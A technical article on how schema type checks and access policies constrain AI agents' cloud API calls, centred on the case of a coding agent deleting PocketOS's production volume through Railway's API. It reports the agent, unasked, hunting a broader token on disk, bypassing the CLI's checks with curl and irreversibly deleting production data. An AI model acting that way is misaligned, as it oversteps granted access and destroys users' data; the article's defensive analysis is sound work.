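# Type-checked interfaces and access policies as limits on what AI agents request from cloud services

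## What a type check decides and what an access policy decides

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly requesting an action from a software tool and reading the result. Many of these tools now belong to cloud providers, companies that rent out servers, storage and databases. Customers create, change and delete these resources by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API). An agent with the right credential can send the same requests as the engineer who set it up.

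Two kinds of check can stop such a request before it takes effect. A type check compares the request with a schema, a machine-readable description of the interface's operations and the types of their inputs and outputs. It rejects requests that name an unknown operation, leave out a required field or put text where a number belongs. An access policy is a set of rules that allows or denies requests by sender, action, resource and conditions. Both are much older than language models, but the difference between them matters more with agents, because a model can write a correctly formed request for something nobody wanted. For example, an agent deleted the production volume of the company PocketOS through the API of Railway, a hosting provider. The API accepted the request and carried it out, so the request was correctly formed.

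### One request, from agent to effect

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out the storage left over from last week's load test. The company rents servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and keeps its data on volumes, which are virtual disks that attach to those servers. One volume, vol-0a11, holds the load-test data and is tagged environment=staging. Staging is a copy of the system that developers use for testing. Another volume, vol-0b22, holds customer records and is tagged environment=production.

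The model first proposes a call to AWS's *DeleteVolume* operation. The operation's reference page lists two parameters specific to it. VolumeId is a required String. DryRun is an optional Boolean (true or false) that makes the service report whether the caller has permission, without deleting anything. A complete proposal therefore needs only the name DeleteVolume and the VolumeId value vol-0a11.

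AWS defines its interfaces with schemas written in Smithy, a modelling language it created. According to the Smithy documentation, every named definition is a shape. Strings, Booleans, integers and timestamps are simple shapes, which can be combined into lists, maps and structures. An operation shape specifies one input structure, one output structure and a set of possible errors. Annotations called traits can constrain a shape, for instance by limiting a string to between 1 and 100 characters. According to Yun's *Introducing Amazon Web Services API models*, Smithy models cover all AWS services, and AWS has generated its software development kits (SDKs) and command-line tool from them since 2018. Smithy can generate clients in ten languages from a single model. A typed SDK is a programming library that presents each remote operation as a function with declared types. For example, the AWS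 library for .NET has a class named DeleteVolumeRequest that holds the parameters of the DeleteVolume operation.

Another way agents often reach an API is through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs offer tools to language models. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software asks a server for its list of tools and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each. The model picks a tool, and the software sends the server its name and arguments. Smithy and MCP are fairly easy to combine. Yun points developers to a sample project that puts an MCP server in front of any service with a Smithy model.

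Before sending a request, the client software attaches a credential, which the service uses to determine the principal, the identity under which the request is made. The principal may be a person's user account, a role that people and programs take on temporarily, or an identity created for the agent alone. Many services use tokens, strings that give whoever holds them access to a certain set of resources and actions, called the token's scope. The agent can use everything in that scope whether or not its task requires it, so security engineers invoke least privilege, the rule that a principal should have only the permissions its task needs.

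MCP requests also carry a client identity, which is easy to confuse with the principal. The July 2026 revision abolished sessions, and each request now carries its own protocol version and a client name. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example "my-app". The client fills in this name itself, so a server needs the credential to decide who may delete what.

The service then evaluates its policies. AWS first gathers a request context, which includes properties of the principal, the role session, the network, the resource and the request, such as the caller's network address, the current time, whether the caller logged in with a second factor, and the tags on the volume. Very little of this appears in the two parameters the model filled in.

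Even if the policies allow the deletion, the service may be unable to perform it. AWS deletes a volume only when it is in the "available" state, meaning that it is not attached to a server. A correctly written request from a fully authorised caller can therefore fail for a reason that neither the type check nor the access policy covers.

### How a policy reaches its answer

The example needs a policy. AWS's *How do I use IAM policy tags* includes a ready-made one that lets a user delete volumes whose Owner tag has the value Mary (IAM, Identity and Access Management, is the AWS permission system). With the tag changed and the rest trimmed, it gives the agent's role the right to delete staging volumes:

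```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:111122223333:volume/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "staging" }
  }
}
```

AWS denies every request by default and allows one only if a policy explicitly permits it, and an explicit denial overrides any number of permissions (AWS, 2025). The only exception to the default is the account's root user, who has full access. That is reason enough never to give an agent the root credential.

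The enforcement code first searches all the policies that apply to the request for a denial, and rejects the request if it finds one. If it finds none, it looks for permissions. Within one account, AWS takes the union of the permissions attached to the principal and those attached to the resource, so for most resources a permission from either source is enough. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* gives the example of a user named Carlos who tries to save a file in a storage bucket meant for logs. A denial applies, so the code rejects his request at the first step, regardless of any permissions in other policies.

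The staging policy above contains no deny statement. It blocks the deletion of vol-0b22 only because none of its statements allow it. If an administrator later attaches a second policy that allows the role every storage operation, the role will be able to delete the production volume. A separate statement that denies DeleteVolume on anything tagged environment=production would still block the deletion.

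### Where a type check can sit

The earliest place to apply a type check is in the model's own output. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and software can restrict the choice at each step. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a system that converts the developer's schema into a grammar. After each token, the system works out which tokens could come next in a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. Once the model has begun a field name, for example, it cannot write a new curly brace. On OpenAI's benchmark of complicated schemas, the constraint raised the model's score to 100%, from the 93% achieved by training alone. The output may still not match the schema if the model refuses the task or reaches its length limit before finishing.

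Anthropic released the same kind of constraint in public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking function that expects a whole number of passengers. Without the constraint, the model might supply the text "two" or "2" instead of the number 2, and the function would break.

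A compiler can do the checking if the agent writes a program against a typed SDK in a compiled language. It rejects a misspelled field before the program runs, so no request reaches the network. A gateway, which is a service between the agent and its tools, can also do the checking by inspecting each call. In MCP, a server can mark a parameter such as the region so that the client copies its value into a header, and a gateway can then act on that value without reading the request body.

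The last check is at the service itself. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, regardless of what the client has already checked, and AWS's sample request for DeleteVolume shows why. The request is a single web address containing the action, the volume's identifier and the authentication parameters, so any program that has the credential and can open a network connection can send it. An agent that also has a command line can skip the typed SDK, the compiler and the tool schema, possibly without bad intent, just because the tool returned an error and the command line was available. Removing the delete function from an SDK does not help much either, because AWS publishes its API models daily and anyone can generate a new client from them.

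A check in a client or gateway binds only callers that have to go through it. An agent has to go through a gateway if the gateway alone holds the credential or the network allows no other outbound route. If the agent can read a working token from a file and reach the service directly, the gateway's checks apply only to the requests the agent sends through the gateway.

### Three properties of a request

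Let r be a request, made up of an operation's name and its arguments, and let S be a schema. WellTyped(r, S) holds when S declares the operation, r supplies every required field and no forbidden one, and each value belongs to the type that S declares for its field. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for helping models that face many tools, filters calls by nearly the same test. It requires that the function exist in the tool set, that the argument names match with no required ones missing, and that the values have the declared data types. A program can compute the answer from r and S alone, without a network connection, and the answer stays the same as long as r and S do. How much the check rules out depends on S. In MCP, a schema that asks only for "an object" accepts an object with any fields.

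A permission decision has more inputs than a type check. Permitted(p, a, o, c) relates a principal p, an action a, a resource o and a context c under the policy in force. The request supplies the action and the name of the resource, the credential determines the principal, and the service fills in the context. So the decision on an identical request can change if a different role sends it, the token expires, or somebody edits the policy or changes the tag on the volume.

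The property the developer cares about is a third one, that the request serves what the user wanted. Neither the type check nor the access policy can determine this, because neither takes the user's wish as an input. A request that matches the user's wish can also fail either check. For example, an agent may choose the right volume but misspell the field, or choose the right volume while using a role that lacks permission to act on it.

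Experiments with schema-constrained output show that a request can match its schema and still not do what the instruction meant. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) took five small models whose outputs had matched the schema between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time and brought all five to 100%. This eliminated errors such as numbers in quotation marks and missing fields, but not failures to do what the instruction meant. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured both validity and accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid, the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5.

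Once the format is right, the remaining errors tend to be wrong values of the right type. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples from a model whose outputs all satisfied the schema. In one, the model chose the wrong option from a fixed list of legal ones. Stronger models presumably make fewer such errors, but the schema does not contribute to that improvement. The Berkeley benchmark also tests abstention, whether a model refrains from calling any tool when no call is appropriate. This may be the most important skill for storage volumes, and a schema for tool calls cannot express it.

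Access policies can come closer to the user's wish by applying least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. If the agent's permissions covered only vol-0a11, most of the harmful requests it might send would fail. But such a policy is hard to write in time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps, whose developers know in advance what the app does and can request matching permissions. An agent's purpose comes from an instruction the user has just typed. In the paper's example, the user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a platform for managing code, that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written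 that policy before the instruction arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy should change again, but by then the agent has already read text from strangers, some of which may be prompt injection (text written to redirect what the agent does).

In practice, people give agents roles that cover a class of tasks, such as deleting staging volumes. Such a role allows more than any one task needs, so it permits some unwanted requests.

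### The four combinations

The volumes and the staging policy are enough to produce every combination of the first two properties.

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-typed** | Delete vol-0a11. The volume disappears. | Delete vol-0b22. The policy stops the request. |
| **Not well-typed** | Delete vol-0a11, with DryRun set to "maybe". The type check stops the request. | Delete vol-0b22, with DryRun set to "maybe". Either check would stop it. |

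The two requests in the top row differ by a few characters inside a string. Under the schema, both are DeleteVolume calls with one String, so only the policy distinguishes load-test leftovers from customer records. It can do so because the service looks up the volume's tag, which neither request contains.

The request at the top left passes both checks, so the service deletes vol-0a11. Neither check determines whether deleting it is a good idea. It may be the load-test volume the developer had in mind, or it may hold a week of measurements that a colleague put there yesterday.

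In the bottom-left cell, the role is allowed to delete the volume, but the request is malformed because the DryRun value, "maybe", is not a Boolean. A malformed request can be classed as permitted or not only if its action and resource are still readable, as they are here. The type check matters in this case because an agent that sends DryRun at all probably wants a rehearsal, and a service that ignored the unreadable value and used the default would delete the volume. A strict service returns an error instead.

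Requests in the bottom right cell have two independent grounds for refusal, but an agent can soon remove one of them by correcting the type error. Under MCP, servers are meant to report invalid inputs in a form that lets the model correct itself and try again, and clients are meant to pass these errors on. This is sensible design, but it means that a capable agent will correct the Boolean on its second attempt. The request then moves to the top right cell, where only the policy blocks it.

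A request can also move from the right-hand column to the left without any change to its text. If someone retags vol-0b22 as staging, its deletion becomes permitted. AWS's *Control access to EC2 resources using resource tags* warns that a user who may change tags can get round a restriction that depends on them, and says administrators should consider explicitly denying that right. An agent whose role included tagging could send two well-typed requests, one to retag the production volume and one to delete it, and each would be permitted when it arrived.

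### How much policy a type can carry

In AWS's published interface, VolumeId is a plain String, so the type check accepts vol-0b22 and any other string. Interfaces can be much stricter. Smithy and JSON Schema (the schema language of MCP) both have enumerations, types that consist of a fixed list of values. If a tool's region field accepts only two European regions, an agent using the tool cannot start a server in Virginia, so the type enforces a rule about where data may be stored. OpenAI's announcement contains another example, perhaps an unintended one. Its sample database tool has a field for the table's name that accepts only "orders", so a model cannot request the customer table through this tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) now allows MCP schemas to use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, which makes more such restrictions possible.

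A schema rule applies equally to everyone who uses the schema. If the region list in a service's interface omits Virginia, no role can request it, whereas an access policy can allow one role to use Virginia and deny another. MCP relaxes this limit slightly by letting a server show different tools to callers with different permissions, so the server can hide a deletion tool from a role without deletion rights. In that case, the access policy determines which tools the schema includes. The server still has to check each call, because a caller can send the name of a tool that was never on its list.

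Programmers can also give staging and production identifiers separate types. A call that passes a ProductionVolumeId to a function that accepts only a StagingVolumeId will then fail to compile, which prevents many mix-ups in the agent's programs. But the cloud service returns both identifiers as strings, so some code has to decide which type vol-0b22 receives. If that code looks up the volume's tag, it enforces the rule at run time and the type records the result. If it relies on the caller's word, an agent that has misread the situation can give the volume the wrong type without realizing it. Even a type that was correct when assigned can become outdated, because the value in the program remains a StagingVolumeId after a colleague promotes the volume to production.

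A provider can avoid the lookup by putting the fact into the identifier. If it issued identifiers beginning with "stg-" for staging and "prod-" for production, a pattern in the schema could tell them apart. This works for facts that never change during the life of a resource. Other facts can change, such as whether a volume is in use, whose data is on it, whether a backup exists and whether the caller's permission is still valid. However narrow the type, these have to be checked when the request arrives.

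MCP tools also carry labels that resemble policy, such as "read-only" and "destructive". The protocol's maintainers describe all of these labels as hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Clients may use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, at least with servers they trust, but guarantees should come from the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

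The specification gives similar guidance on handles, the identifiers that a server returns so that the agent can refer to a shopping basket or an open transaction in its next call. On a server that authenticates its callers, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it. A capability is an unforgeable value that lets whoever holds it perform an action. TACIT, a system that writes permissions into a program's types, depends on such values. A volume identifier, by contrast, is an ordinary string that an agent can copy from a log file, find in an email or guess.

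## The deletion of PocketOS's production volume through Railway's API

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production volume of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. The agent was the AI coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It needed only two strings to delete the volume, the volume's identifier and a token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

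Two first-hand accounts describe the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written after the company had recovered the database. The accounts print the same request but differ on the tokens and the backups.

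### From a credential mismatch to a deleted volume

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line tool.

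The agent then used curl, a program that sends web requests from the command line, to post this to Railway's API with the token attached:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The deletion took nine seconds. Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether several environments shared the volume's identifier. Much of the press called this a confession. Futurism cautions that Crane's account is not fully reliable because it relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis. That seems right, since a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation that may not match what caused the action. The deletion request is much better evidence, because both companies published it.

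### Dates, backups and recovery

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Crane and Abdelwahab describe the backups differently. Crane writes that Railway kept volume backups in the same volume as the data, so one call destroyed both, and he quotes Railway's documentation in support. He restored from his newest usable backup, which was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that customers can schedule their own backups and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He says the deletion cascaded to the backup records, which made the backups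 "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Crane was right about what a customer could see and use that weekend, but a copy of the data survived somewhere, because Railway recovered it.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, published before the data was recovered, described months of wiped data and a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, however, the thirty hours are how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. PocketOS still lost a weekend and a good deal of manual work.

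Another Railway customer had been less fortunate eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database service with two volumes mounted at the same path. The customer tried to resolve the conflict by deleting one of them with *volumeDelete*, but chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The post does not mention an agent, so apparently a person could make the same mistake with the same call. It also appears that an ordinary support request did not get the data restored from the off-site copies.

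### Why the request passed both checks

Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which the server publishes a typed schema and checks each request against it before running it. Operations that change data are called mutations. *Public API*, Railway's documentation for developers, calls the schema "the contract". A request that names an unknown field gets HTTP status 400 and the code GRAPHQL_VALIDATION_FAILED. A well-formed request from a caller without the necessary rights gets status 200 and the message "Not Authorized". A developer can therefore tell from the error whether a request failed the schema check or the authorization check.

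Neither check stopped the agent's request. Railway ships a copy of the schema with its command-line tool, and an older version, 3.9.2, declares the mutation like this:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: String!): Boolean!
```

The exclamation mark means the value is required and cannot be null. The agent named an existing mutation and supplied its one argument as a string, so the request was well-typed. As with AWS's VolumeId, any other string would also have passed the type check. GraphQL's separate ID type, which Railway uses for a volume's *id* field, would not have helped because it also accepts arbitrary strings.

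The declaration predates the incident, but the mutation's signature seems unchanged. In a later bug report, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon still calls the mutation with only a volume identifier.

The token also permitted the request. According to Abdelwahab, it had account scope, the broadest Railway offers, and the API treated the call as it would have treated one from a deployment script. Crane had meant the token for domains, but the server had no rule limiting it to that purpose, which was recorded at most in the token's name.

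### Would separate identifier types have stopped it?

If the agent really did take a production volume for a staging one, the separate types StagingVolumeId and ProductionVolumeId look like the natural remedy.

The first difficulty is that Railway's volume identifiers are not specific to an environment, because a Volume in the schema belongs to a project. The environment is recorded on a different type, VolumeInstance. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes this type as a "volume in a specific environment", and one volume can have several instances. The mutation that updates instances takes an optional environment, and if the caller omits it, the update applies to every instance of the volume. *volumeDelete* has no environment argument, and the schema has no mutation for deleting a single instance. Railway would have to offer deletion per environment before it could introduce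 a StagingVolumeId.

Neither account settles whether the deleted volume also had an instance in staging. If it did, a mutation that removed only the staging instance would have spared the production data, with or without new types. If the volume existed only in production, separate types would have caught the error under these conditions:

- Railway assigns the type from its own records.
- The agent calls the staging function. This fits its explanation, but the explanation is weak evidence.
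- The agent takes the type error as a reason to stop. The account-wide token would also have permitted the production function, so the agent could have switched to it. It had already responded to one obstacle by searching the disk for another credential, which isn't encouraging.
- The server does the checking.

The last condition matters most here because the agent bypassed Railway's client software. Railway writes its command-line tool in Rust and generates the tool's typed requests from the schema at compile time. Before deleting a volume, version 5.6.1 of the tool determines which environment the user is in, fetches that environment's volumes and accepts only a name or identifier from that list, according to its source code. A user in staging who enters the identifier of a production-only volume gets a "not found" error. This check does nearly what separate types would do, but at run time.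 The tool then asks for confirmation, with "no" as the default, and for a two-factor code if the account uses them.

After the environment lookup and the prompt, the tool sends *volumeDelete* with the volume's identifier as its only argument. The agent used curl to send the same mutation directly, without running the tool's code, so it skipped both steps. The curl command would also have bypassed a StagingVolumeId type in Railway's Rust library.

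GraphQL lets a service define its own types and supply the code that validates them, so Railway's server could reject production identifiers in a staging mutation, whatever program sent them. Railway could instead make *volumeDelete* require an environment and have the server refuse the request if the volume had no instance there. This would be less elegant, and it goes beyond a type check because it needs a database lookup, but it would probably do as much good. An agent that thought it was working in staging would have had to write "staging" in the request, and the server could then have found the contradiction.

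Either design protects against confusion between environments. An agent that had decided to delete the production volume would simply name production.

### Which token would have blocked the call

Railway has four levels of token access. The third column applies each of them to the PocketOS request.

| Token | What it opens | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | Allows it. The agent held this one. |
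| Workspace | All resources in one workspace | Blocks it only if production is in a different workspace |
| Project | One environment of one project | A staging token blocks it. A production token allows it. |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approved for an outside application | Depends on the approved permissions |

Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is in effect a master key. He is wrong about environments, since the older schema already contains a mutation that creates "a token for a project that has access to a specific environment". But Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation page didn't make the choice of level obvious, and that the easiest path gave Crane more access than he needed.

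Crane has a stronger case about which operations a token allows. His token was for managing domains, and a company's customer-facing domains normally point at production, so the narrowest of Railway's three ordinary token types for the job would have been a project token for the production environment. 0xsikipon writes in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a feature request on Railway's forum, that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes. Even if Crane had chosen that token, the agent could probably have used it to delete the production volume. Account, workspace and project tokens differ only in where they work, but Crane needed one limited to certain operations. AWS policies name individual actions, so an AWS administrator could have written a rule that covered only domains. Railway's nearest equivalent is OAuth, where users grant more granular permissions, but the company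 designed it for third-party applications.

The user in the same forum post reports that project tokens cannot rename a volume because the renaming mutation takes only a volume identifier, without the environment the server needs to check the token's scope. The server returns "Not Authorized", and the user has to use a broader token. This gap in the typed interface leads people to use tokens with more permissions than they need. The known declaration of *volumeDelete* also lacks an environment, yet project tokens can use it, perhaps because the server looks the environment up. According to Railway's documentation, a project token works only for its own environment. The "blocks it" entry in the table is based on that statement, but no published test shows a staging token failing to delete a production volume.

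In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account with minimal permissions. That is sound advice, although his company sells security products. It would not have been enough at PocketOS, because an agent with a staging-only token could still have found Crane's account token on the disk. The broadest credential an agent can read determines what it can do, so Crane's token had to be removed as well.

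### Undoing, reviewing and expiring

Railway's main repair gives customers time to undo a deletion, but it doesn't prevent the request. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, *volumeDelete* now performs a soft deletion, which schedules the volume for removal and keeps the data for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. Railway also delays the deletion of the backups. The repair works for every client, including curl, because the server enforces it, and nobody has to recognise the request as a mistake beforehand. It would have saved antjanlaban's data as well as Crane's.

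Abdelwahab concludes that the problem cannot happen again. In the changelog, Railway promises only that an agent can't wipe out data in a single round trip. Someone still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours to recover the data. Crane noticed at once because his customers' business depended on the database, but a volume of old archives could be deleted on a Friday afternoon and be beyond recovery by Sunday evening. In August 2026, the documentation page on managing volumes still described API deletion as permanent.

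Soft deletion of volumes does not cover damage inside a volume. An agent with a database password can empty the tables through the database's own commands, and Railway then has no volume deletion to reverse. Three months after the PocketOS incident, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had confused a developer's production database with a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. So newer models can still confuse the two environments, and how much data a customer recovers depends on which operations the provider has made reversible.

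Railway's staged changes feature can prevent a deletion by collecting proposed changes, showing them to the user and applying nothing until someone presses deploy. Railway's assistant, Railway Agent, stages all destructive operations. The control depends on a person committing the changes, but a reply in a support thread by aharrell, in *Fried-Rice*, explains that the *environmentPatchCommitStaged* mutation commits them through the API. An agent with a sufficiently broad token could therefore both stage and approve a deletion. The PocketOS agent's deletion was never staged, because *volumeDelete* acted directly.

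Confirmation prompts have the same weakness. The command-line tool's *--yes* option skips the prompt, and the help text includes a deletion command with that option already filled in. Crane asks for confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His suggestion of typing the volume's name would not meet that standard, because a model can type the name too. His suggestion of approval by text message or email might meet it, as long as the agent can't read the messages. The server would also have to withhold the deletion until the approval arrived, or an agent could bypass the prompt with curl, as this one did.

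Short-lived tokens would block a different step in the sequence. Users log in to Railway's MCP server through the browser, and Abdelwahab writes that the resulting tokens expire soon and are not stored on disk. If Crane's domain token had expired before 24 April, the agent could not have used it. Expiry does not prevent misuse of a token that is still valid, though, and this deletion took nine seconds. Railway also still offers the older kind of token, in the form of account tokens for personal scripts. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, reports that after a security breach on 21 October 2026, Railway invalidated all API and project tokens created before the breach. Cancelling everyone's tokens at once is more disruptive than letting them expire.

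When users connect an agent to the MCP server, they also choose which workspaces and projects it may access. Abdelwahab does not mention being able to choose an environment. If staging and production belong to the same project, as Railway's design encourages, the agent may well get access to both.

Two other controls would not have applied. Administrators can mark an environment as restricted, which hides its variables and logs from ordinary members, but this only limits members who aren't administrators, and the agent was using a token with the founder's own access. Administrators can also switch on a feature called Guardrails, but when Abdelwahab wrote, its only two policies covered public domains and network proxies, not volumes.

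### Can predefined tools stop an agent from going rogue?

Abdelwahab's boldest claim is that because the MCP server offers a specific set of predefined tools, "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue."

If an agent can reach Railway only through a fixed list of tools, and none of those tools can delete a volume, the agent cannot delete one even if it misreads its task. This is a stronger guarantee than a confirmation prompt, which the agent could approve itself.

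But a predefined list of tools guarantees that an agent can't request an operation only if the list leaves that operation out. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a community-built server for Railway that includes a tool named *volume_delete*. The tool takes a volume identifier as a string and sends the same *volumeDelete* mutation that the PocketOS agent sent. If the server held a token as broad as Crane's, an agent restricted to it could have made the same mistake through this predefined, typed tool instead of curl.

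Even if the list included no destructive tools, the agent would still choose the arguments. A tool that changes a service's settings can take production offline if the agent passes the wrong service, even though the tool is working as its developers intended. Railway partly addresses this in its own assistant by staging destructive operations for review, so some of the protection Abdelwahab credits to the list comes from the review.

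The claim also assumes that the agent uses only the listed tools. The agent at PocketOS could run commands, read files on disk and reach Railway's API directly. Adding Railway's MCP server would have given it another way to reach Railway without removing the existing ones. For the tool list to limit the agent, Crane would have had to delete the old token or run the agent where it could not read the token.

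## Encore: an interface without the dangerous settings

Encore's *What Happens When You Give an AI Agent Your AWS Credentials* (2026) extends the idea of a tool list without destructive operations to a whole programming interface. Encore, which sells a platform for deploying backend software, is arguing for its own product. It claims that an agent should get an interface in which dangerous configurations can't be written, because checking the agent's output against the full cloud API will always leave gaps.

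### A database in one line

Encore calls its approach infrastructure from code. The developer or agent writes an application in TypeScript or Go and declares the resources it needs in the same files. This line declares a PostgreSQL database:

```
const db = new SQLDatabase("orders", { migrations: "./migrations" });
```

Encore's database constructor takes the database's name and the path to a folder of migrations, the SQL files that create and change its tables. The constructor for a message topic, which lets one part of an application notify others, needs only a name, a message type and a delivery guarantee. Neither constructor has a parameter for the network, access roles or firewall rules (security groups in AWS). Encore's compiler reports a missing migrations folder or a message of the wrong type as an error before anything deploys.

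When the code deploys, the platform reads the declarations and creates matching resources. The line above produces a local PostgreSQL container on a developer's machine, an RDS database (Amazon's managed database service) on AWS, and a Cloud SQL database on Google's cloud (Encore, 2026). The platform fills in everything the line omits. According to Encore's *AWS Infrastructure*, it puts the database server in a private part of the network with no direct internet access, allows connections only from the part where the application's containers run, encrypts the storage, and turns on deletion protection.

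The argument for this interface is strongest when the agent goes wrong. The agent may misread its task, copy a bad example or follow a prompt injection, but it still can't use this interface to put the database on the public internet, because there is no field for that. Nobody has to recognise the mistake or write a rule against it beforehand, and trying again doesn't help even a more capable model.

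Deletion works similarly. If the agent removes the line that declares the database, the platform keeps the database. Encore's *Managing Infrastructure* states that the platform deletes databases, storage buckets and queues only after the application stops using them and a user manually confirms the deletion. Encore application code therefore has no equivalent of the request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

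### The same database in Terraform

Encore contrasts its interface with that of Terraform, the most widely used tool for infrastructure as code. Terraform users describe the resources they want in files written in a configuration language called HCL. The *validate* command checks the files against the declared types, *plan* lists the changes needed to make the cloud match the files, and *apply* makes those changes.

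Here is a private, encrypted database, leaving out its engine, size and login details:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  publicly_accessible    = false
  storage_encrypted      = true
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.app_only.id]
}
```

And here is a public, unencrypted one, with a security group that admits every address on the internet:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
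  publicly_accessible    = true
  storage_encrypted      = false
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.open_to_all.id]
}
```

Both files pass the type checker because each gives Booleans for the first two fields and a list of strings for the third. The Encore declaration has none of these fields.

It is easier for an agent to leave the database unencrypted than to expose it. AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon RDS* treats public accessibility and security groups as separate settings, and network access is off until someone adds a rule, so an agent has to get at least two things wrong to expose the database. It can leave the database unencrypted by omitting one line, because *storage_encrypted* defaults to false, according to KICS's *DB Instance Storage Not Encrypted*. AWS uses this omission as its example of a faulty configuration.

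Encore concedes that a platform engineer would catch the difference in review, but worries about volume, since an agent can produce ten services in an afternoon, each with its own Terraform files. Encore's *How to Let AI Agents Deploy Safely to AWS or GCP* (2026) cites a Spacelift survey of 406 infrastructure decision-makers, 78% of whom said they use AI to generate infrastructure code without thorough review. Spacelift sells tools for managing such code, so the figure deserves some caution, but it would have to be very wrong for review to be a dependable control.

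### Do scanners only block listed faults?

The usual remedy is to scan the configuration, or the plan Terraform computes from it, before anything changes in the cloud. Checkov comes with ready-made checks. Sentinel is a policy language from HashiCorp, which makes Terraform. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general rule engine that reads the plan as a JSON file. A typical rule, Aqua Security's *no public db access*, fails any database with *publicly_accessible* set to true and rates the fault critical.

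Encore recommends running these tools but calls them "a blocklist approach applied to an unconstrained space". AWS has over 1,500 resource types, and a scanner accepts any setting that no rule forbids. In Encore's example, a security team blocks public RDS instances. A month later the agent starts using Aurora Serverless, which has different settings, and the rule doesn't cover it.

This is a fair description of common practice. Styra's *Policy-based Infrastructure Guardrails with Terraform and OPA* describes most infrastructure policies as checking the planned changes for values that violate a rule. But the tools also allow a policy that rejects every plan by default and accepts only what it lists.

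A policy that denies by default can still approve dangerous changes. An older version of Open Policy Agent's *Terraform Testing* tutorial denies by default, but approves any plan that leaves access roles alone and scores below 30 points. Deleting an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 100 points, and creating a server adds 1. Databases have no weight, so a plan that creates a public database appears to score zero and pass. The tutorial is only meant to teach the rule language, but readers could easily copy the mistake.

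A real allowlist has to cover both resource types and their settings. *Open Policy Agent for AWS and Terraform* (2023), a tutorial on a personal blog, aims to let Terraform create, change or delete only approved AWS resources. This kind of rule would reject the Aurora clusters in the earlier example until someone approved them, because they are a different resource type. It doesn't distinguish between the two configurations above, which use the same type. To do that, the policy must also require *publicly_accessible* to be false, *storage_encrypted* to be true and the security group to come from an approved set.

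Requiring the safe value also works better than forbidding the dangerous one. A rule that looks for *storage_encrypted = false* can miss a file that omits the line, but a rule that requires *true* rejects that file. Similarly, a default-deny rule can reject a plan when Terraform can't yet determine a value. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* warns that plans lack some information, including the results of functions Terraform hasn't evaluated, and tells policy authors to confirm that the plan contains what they need.

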